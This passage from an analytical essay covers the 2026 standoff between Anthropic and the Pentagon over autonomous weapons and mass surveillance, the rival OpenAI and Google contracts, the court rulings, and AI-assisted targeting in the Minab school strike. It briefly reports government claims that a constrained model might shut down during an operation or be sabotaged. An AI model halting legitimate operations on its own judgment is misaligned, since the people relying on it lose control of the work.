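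Anthropic refused on February 26. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had also worked on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, gave different reasons for the two exceptions. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life, so a promise to obey the law would not address his worry.

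His objection to fully autonomous weapons was mostly about reliability. He supported partially autonomous weapons and thought fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defense, but he considered current models too unreliable to power them. He said he had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving them. He would presumably drop the objection if a model were reliable enough and had proper oversight.

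The Pentagon held that its software must be available for "all lawful purposes", as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. It also argued in court that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during an operation. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei wrote that no private company should take part in "operational decision-making" and that his exceptions covered only broad areas of use. Both sides therefore accepted that the military makes military decisions, but they disagreed about whether a supplier may rule out a whole category of use in advance.

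On February 27 President Trump announced that all federal agencies would stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he was designating the company a "supply chain risk". According to Amodei, the government had previously reserved that label for US adversaries. The Pentagon made the designation formal in early March and ordered its offices to remove Claude within 180 days.

### What the other companies signed

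OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the day Trump and Hegseth acted. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) claimed that the deal had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. It named three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. A few days later, the two sides added a more explicit ban on surveillance of Americans to the agreement.

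The Next Web reported that Google followed in April with a contract for "any lawful government purpose". More than 580 employees had signed a letter against such a deal. The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* quotes their argument that on classified networks, harmful uses might occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". Management went ahead this time, although The Next Web also cites a Bloomberg report that Google had quietly left a drone-swarm project.

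| Company | Limit on autonomous weapons | Means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (terms the Pentagon rejected) | No fully autonomous weapons, even where they are lawful | A ban in the contract |
| OpenAI | The model may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | OpenAI runs the model and its safety software in the cloud, has cleared staff involved, and can end the contract after a breach |
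| Google | The model "should not be used for" autonomous weapons, including target selection, without "appropriate human oversight and control" | No veto over lawful operational decisions |

Google must also help adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to reporting by The Information cited in eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*.

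In the earlier example, a commander sends a drone to hunt for enemy radars in a desert. Anthropic's terms would prohibit Claude from running that drone. OpenAI's clause might allow its model to do so, because such a mission can satisfy Directive 3000.09. OpenAI's cloud-only rule is a stronger obstacle because it keeps the model off the drone itself, but a drone with a good data link could still take instructions from a distant computer. Whether Google's contract allows the mission depends on what counts as appropriate.

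OpenAI said that its contract locked in the laws and policies then in force, so later changes couldn't loosen the limits. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) concluded from Supreme Court precedent and a standard treatise on contracts that this appears to be wrong. The contract's published wording is another reason for doubt. It cites the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 by date, but only in a sentence about testing, and the clause on human control refers only to an undated "Department policy". Whether later changes could loosen the limits became a practical question in June 2026, when the president ordered a new version of the directive.

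OpenAI also promised to keep its own cleared personnel "in the loop". These engineers and safety researchers help the customer and provide "additional assurance" about how it uses the model. The company introduced this new role for the human in the loop.

In July 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to AI companies about classified-network agreements that the Pentagon had announced on May 1. She warned that the "all lawful use" terms would permit mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons with little or no human oversight (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). OpenAI would answer that its contract rules out both.

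### Two courts

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and the company challenged both. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. She found that officials wanted to make an example of the company and had no "articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would actually sabotage its model" (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). Lin also blocked the government-wide ban, but the Pentagon remained free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026).

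On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation and thought it reasonable to designate a company that had refused these uses, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models could shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail.

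The rulings concern different laws, but they disagree about the government's motive. They also show that the Pentagon was guarding against the company that made the model, whereas Anderson's panel had worried about a malicious user and AI control researchers worry about the model itself. Government lawyers told Lin that AI models are so enormous and opaque that the department can't evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. An AI control researcher might make the same point to argue for more safeguards, but the Pentagon used it to justify removing a supplier that insisted on them.

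Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment if they refuse the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings for the executive. Those cases are weak evidence for the prediction unless we also know how many such rulings the court left alone.

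The Pentagon began moving the classified work to other companies' models before the outcome was known. In September its technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He also said it had been a mistake to rely on a single model, no matter which company made it.

### Maven in the war on Iran

Maven continued after Google left. Palantir's Maven Smart System became a tool for planning strikes, and it reportedly used Claude when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026, the day after Hegseth's deadline. Newsweek reported in "How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI" (November 2026) that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. The average doesn't measure how long anyone spent on a given target, because many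 people work in parallel and planners may have chosen some targets well before the war.

On the first day, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg counted at least 123 children among the dead.

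AI's role in the strike is still disputed. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site as a target. Bloomberg also spoke to officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, who blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. Erfan (2026) reported this in a newsletter under the headline *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, which leaves out three of the four causes. Outlook India reported in "Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery" (September 2026) that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

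The Pentagon could settle some of this but has not. It opened an inquiry in March and interviewed service members who took part in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July lawmakers demanded the findings, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had still not released them by November 26.

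Amodei said in June that a human makes the final call, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike, according to The Next Web's "Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used..." (June 2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision in that strike. Neither man claimed to have witnessed the decision.

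Even if they are right, the approval may have added as little as the Patriot crew's did in 2003, if the person who gave it saw only old images. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian drone developer saw the strike as a familiar danger of *semi*-autonomous warfare.

Anthropic's exceptions would not have prevented this strike, the worst known failure of the war. A person probably approved the target, in which case the strike involved no fully autonomous weapon, and Anthropic had long allowed Claude to do intelligence analysis and operational planning. For months the company and the Pentagon fought over a different problem, machines that attack without anyone's approval.

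US Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to check intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). The use of AI as a checker resembles what Fitts suggested in 1951, that machines might monitor people. An AI check could catch an outdated image that a tired analyst would miss, but it won't help much if both AI systems rely on the same old data.

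### Has buying replaced patronage?

On one reading of these events, the Pentagon, which once influenced civilian AI as a patron, now does so as a customer. Hegseth demanded one phrase for all AI contracts, and OpenAI's and Google's contain close versions of it. Google also agreed to help adjust its safety settings, while the company that refused lost its place as a Pentagon supplier.

The Pentagon's influence seems to have come more from its power to punish a supplier than from the size of its contracts. Anthropic's contract was worth at most $200 million, while the company says the designation has cost it billions in lost business. The Pentagon also tried to stop its other contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. A research sponsor could decline to renew a grant, but ARPA never used anything like this power on the AI laboratories of the 1960s.

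The timing is a problem for this reading. OpenAI dropped its ban on military use in 2024, and Google dropped its weapons promise in early 2025, before either signed its $200 million contract and well before Hegseth's order. The companies may have been preparing to sell to the military, or they may have changed their minds about military work. Fortune (2026) contrasts Google's retreat in 2018 with its firmness in 2026. A decline in employees' power could explain that difference without any pressure from the Pentagon.

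Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, thinks this market is bad for safety. She specializes in the safety of AI in autonomous weapons, and in 2020 and 2021 she helped assess the risks of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, while working at the company. She believes leading companies are far too cavalier about using generative AI where mistakes are dangerous.

Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West set out a fuller version of the argument in "Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security" (2025). Engineers of nuclear and defense systems traditionally have to show that a system stays within a risk limit agreed in advance. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies have replaced this with looser, poorly defined ideas of safety, and that talk of an arms race helps the companies get their products adopted anyway. In civil aviation, for instance, engineers have to show that a failure that could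 destroy an airliner will occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. General-purpose chatbots come with no comparable figure for how often they will make errors such as mistaking a school for a barracks.

Minab is consistent with this warning, though old images and staff cuts could have caused the same error without a chatbot. Anthropic's refusal is a partial counterexample, because the supplier said its own product was too unreliable and the military wanted the restriction removed. Khlaaf could reply that Anthropic applied this caution to autonomous weapons but not to planning, where a wrong answer can also kill people.

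She thinks companies are weakening the strict standards she defends, which are partly military. If she is right, a civilian idea of safety is changing the military, which partly conflicts with the idea that military needs are shaping civilian AI.

That is close to the second reading, in which companies bring their own idea of oversight to the customer. Anthropic's exceptions and OpenAI's red lines both went beyond a promise to obey the law. OpenAI also insisted on running its own safety software and involving its own researchers, habits of a company that sells a service over the internet. On this reading, the Pentagon fought Anthropic because the company's ideas were foreign to it.

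When Anthropic explained its disagreement with the Pentagon, it used terms that the Pentagon had helped to define. Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that take humans "out of the loop entirely" and automate "selecting and engaging targets". The first phrase follows Human Rights Watch's categories, which drew on an Air Force plan, and the second nearly repeats the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09.

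This doesn't show that Anthropic's view of oversight came from military patronage. Anyone negotiating over weapons has to use words the other side understands, and by 2026 both sides could take those words from public documents. Sheridan and Verplank had published their ten levels of automation more than forty years before Anthropic existed. Both sides' statements also came from executives and lawyers who expected a lawsuit, so they are better evidence of what each side wanted that year than of where its ideas came from.

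Disputes are also a poor source of evidence about how military patronage shaped AI, because people don't argue about assumptions they share. Nobody in the Anthropic case questioned that someone should have the authority to order an attack, or that oversight belongs to the people operating the system rather than those it might harm. If military patronage did build assumptions like these into AI, neither side would have had a reason to mention them in court.
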